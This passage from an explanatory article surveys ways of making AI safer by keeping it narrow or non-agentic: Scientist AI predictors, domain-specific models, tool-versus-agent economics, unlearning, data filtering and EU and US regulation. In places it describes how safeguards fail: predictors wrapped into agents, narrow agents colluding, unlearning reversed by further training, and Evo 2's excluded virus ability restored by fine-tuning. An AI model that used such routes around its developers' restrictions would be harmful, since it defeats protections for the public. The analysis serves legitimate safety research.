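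Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how to train such a system without giving it hidden goals. Most text would enter the training data as a record of who said what. "The earth is flat" would become "someone wrote that the earth is flat", so the system would have to explain the statement instead of learning to repeat it. Training would also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. Under certain assumptions, they prove that

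$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

- $P(\text{dangerous})$ is the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would make a specified harm too likely even with the guardrail in place.
- $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among possible predictors with about the same training error, before training favors any of them.
- $C$ is the most that training could multiply that share.

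If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. Bengio and his colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because a serious, deliberate harm would take many coordinated wrong answers. They expect $C$ to be small because training would not reward those answers. They have not measured either value, and nobody has finished building a system that meets the paper's requirements.

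A system that only predicts can also become part of one that acts. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, and have software carry out each answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2025 paper and would use the guardrail, backed by laws, to refuse dangerous questions. The 2026 proof does not cover misuse or agents that people build around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent checks and operational controls.

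### Superhuman in chosen fields

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, announced a plan for "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems with limited autonomy that "tend towards the domain specific". He expects several focused systems to be easier to contain than one that can do everything.

His main example is medicine. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors got about 20% right. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, so the comparison exaggerates the system's advantage over ordinary medical practice.

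MAI-DxO gets its answers by coordinating general-purpose language models, so it is not really narrow. The software around the models restricts it to medicine, but someone with access to the models could use them for something else. Suleyman also wants to build a very broad product, an AI companion for everyone that helps them learn, work and feel supported.

It is also unclear how much capability Microsoft would give up. Albergotti's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025) reported that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability. But Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) read the same announcement as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in the race to build AGI. Suleyman acknowledges that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely, and that preventing this would take coordination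 among companies and governments.

### A model that knows only beams

*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) proposes language models that learn a single domain from reliable data and are, by design, incompetent at everything else. The name comes from a theory that autistic people concentrate their attention on a few interests.

The test model, Mini-Enedina, has 37.5 million parameters. It analyzes the shafts that transmit power in machines, using Timoshenko beam theory, a set of equations for how beams deform. A conventional program generated 60,000 problems with solutions and checked them. On 6,000 problems that the model had not trained on, all its answers passed automatic checks of their structure and numbers. But on the hardest problems, it ended its answer correctly only 85% of the time.

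When the researchers asked Mini-Enedina about history, literature or general physics, it repeated itself and produced nothing coherent. They would have preferred a clear refusal, but a user would at least notice that something was wrong. Visible failure can greatly reduce how often users are misled. Suppose 5% of users' questions are outside a model's domain, and it gets 1% of the others wrong. If it answers the outside questions with gibberish, it misleads users about 1% of the time. If it gives believable wrong answers to half of the outside questions, it misleads them about 3.5% of the time.

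This was a very small demonstration. The test problems came from the same program as the training problems, and no engineer assessed the answers. Leitão Filho and colleagues also did not compare Mini-Enedina with a general-purpose model trained further on the same data, so they cannot tell whether training it from scratch helped.

Narrow training does not guarantee that failures will be obvious. Questions about literature are an easy test of whether a model trained on beam problems fails visibly. A question about a flat metal plate looks much more like a beam problem, so the model might answer it with neat but wrong calculations. Bhatia's puzzle model had also learned only one task, yet it made wrong moves with great confidence on nearly solved boards.

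### Would tools lose to agents?

Even if a restricted system is safer, people may prefer one that does more. In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action is best, but a tool displays the result and an agent carries it out. A navigation app is a tool because it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

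The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will win this competition for two reasons. The first is economic. A person who has to approve every trade slows down even a fast program, and a rival that removes the person avoids that delay. People can also make the results worse. In chess, a person working with a program used to have an advantage over a program alone, but Branwen writes that by about 2007 the human partners' mistakes were increasingly deciding games.

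The second reason is that agents can learn better, because they can choose which experiments to run, which data to study and how long to work on a problem. An agent can also simply answer questions when that is best, so the best possible agent is never worse than the best possible tool.

That last argument compares ideal systems. A real agent's extra options also give it more ways to fail, and language models acquire much of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, which requires no action in the world. The economic argument has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that companies now sell agents because customers want them.

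A good planning tool might even recommend that its owner let it act, since the AI itself is one of the resources its owner has. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the best way to reach a goal with those resources.

General-purpose models have a similar advantage over narrow ones, because a company can reuse one for a new job. Unless a specialist model is cheaper overall, companies would probably choose it only if laws or liability pushed them to. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the spread of agents, but expects the economic pressure to continue.

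### Side effects outside the domain

A narrow system can do exactly what people ask and still cause harm, because it has no information about the rest of the world. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions Braess's paradox, in which a new shortcut makes traffic worse. A standard example shows how a navigation app could cause this:

1. Every morning, 4,000 drivers travel between two towns. There are two routes, and each combines a highway that always takes 45 minutes with a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it.
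2. Half the drivers take each route. The narrow roads take 20 minutes, so every trip takes 65 minutes.
3. The app discovers a shortcut that connects the two narrow roads and takes almost no time. A narrow road takes 40 minutes even if all 4,000 drivers use it, which is still faster than a highway.
4. The app therefore sends everyone along both narrow roads. Every trip now takes 80 minutes.

The app gave each driver the fastest route available, which added 15 minutes to everyone's trip. It could have avoided this by predicting how all the drivers would respond to its advice.

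However, giving a system more knowledge of its effects makes it less narrow, and some of that knowledge is dangerous. A medical program that understood how patients react to bad news could explain a diagnosis more kindly, but it could also manipulate patients more easily. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a Scientist AI check the actions of narrow agents. The agents could remain narrow, but their safety would depend on a system with very broad knowledge. Bengio and colleagues also warn that narrow agents could collude with one another.

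Keeping an AI narrow does not prevent harm within its domain, as the drug-design program that proposed toxic molecules showed. Aguirre acknowledges this by comparing a tool to a chainsaw, which is not safe just because it is easier to control than a pet tiger.

### Can developers keep a capable model narrow?

Developers can try to remove the most dangerous knowledge from a general-purpose model while keeping its benefits. In machine unlearning, they train the model further to disrupt its responses on one subject, such as biological weapons, while preserving its responses on others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that even methods designed to resist tampering withstand only a few hundred steps of training meant to reverse them. This suggests that unlearning hides much of the knowledge without erasing it.

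Filtering removes the dangerous material before the model learns it. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Software flagged documents that contained suspicious terms, and a second program decided which of those documents to leave out. The resulting models were more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models with safeguards added after pretraining, and their other abilities hardly declined.

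The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in their instructions. A filtered model with internet access might therefore find much of what its developers left out. Filtering should work better for abilities that depend on particular facts than for those that come from general skill. Breaking into a computer, for example, uses much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing software, so a developer could not remove all of it without making the model a worse programmer.

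Specialist models have the same problem on a smaller scale. Evo 2, released by the Arc Institute and its partners in 2025, analyzes and generates DNA sequences. Its developers excluded viruses that infect people, other animals and plants from its training data. James Black and colleagues later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. Evo 2's developers cannot prevent such further training because anyone can download the model.

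A general-purpose model is still general after one subject is removed. Making it narrow would mean removing almost everything outside one task, which could damage its skill at that task if the skill draws on broad knowledge. It may be easier to train a small model to copy a general-purpose model's answers on one task, a method Bengio and colleagues mention. The small model never learns the other subjects, but somebody still has to build the general-purpose model first and keep it secure.

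### How the EU AI Act treats generality

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models because of their generality, while its rules for narrow systems depend on how people use them. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets both criteria but can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, does not qualify.

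Providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Systemic risk means that a model's advanced abilities could cause serious and widespread harm to public health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add others.

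For other AI, the law's rules depend mainly on how it is used. The law bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and classifies others as high-risk, including hiring and deciding who gets credit. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery can also be high-risk. Strict rules therefore apply to a simple program that ranks job applicants, but almost none apply to a superhuman chess program.

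An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The main dates are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| First bans on particular uses | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines | August 2, 2026 |
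| Ban on "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of people | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

As of December 2026, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models, but the Act's main duties for narrow high-risk systems do not yet apply.

### A gap for biological models

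A specialist biological model can be powerful without fitting either part of the Act. Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Multiplying these numbers together and then by six, a standard rule of thumb, gives an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁴ training calculations. That is about 20 times the first threshold in the Commission's guidelines, but Evo 2 generates DNA, not text or images. The estimate is also well below the threshold for systemic risk.

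Designing DNA is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act exempts models that people develop and use only for scientific research. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk only if the model is general-purpose. It could argue that a model with many biological uses qualifies, since its test for generality is only a guide.

The Act still covers a general-purpose agent that operates a biological tool. The official code of practice for the most advanced models includes biological weapons among the risks providers should assess. But a skilled biologist can use the specialist model directly, without such an agent, though other laws on dangerous pathogens may apply.

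In October 2023, US President Joe Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have far exceeded the lower threshold. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's advanced AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 but did not restore the biological threshold. It covers only models that learn from broad data, produce general output, adapt to many tasks and use more than 10²⁶ calculations in training. Evo 2 used far fewer, and even a larger biological model might be too specialized for the law to cover.

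Even Biden's order would almost certainly not have covered the small drug-design model at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, because training it took so little computing power. A rule that covered such models would have to depend on what they can do, and someone would have to test them for that.
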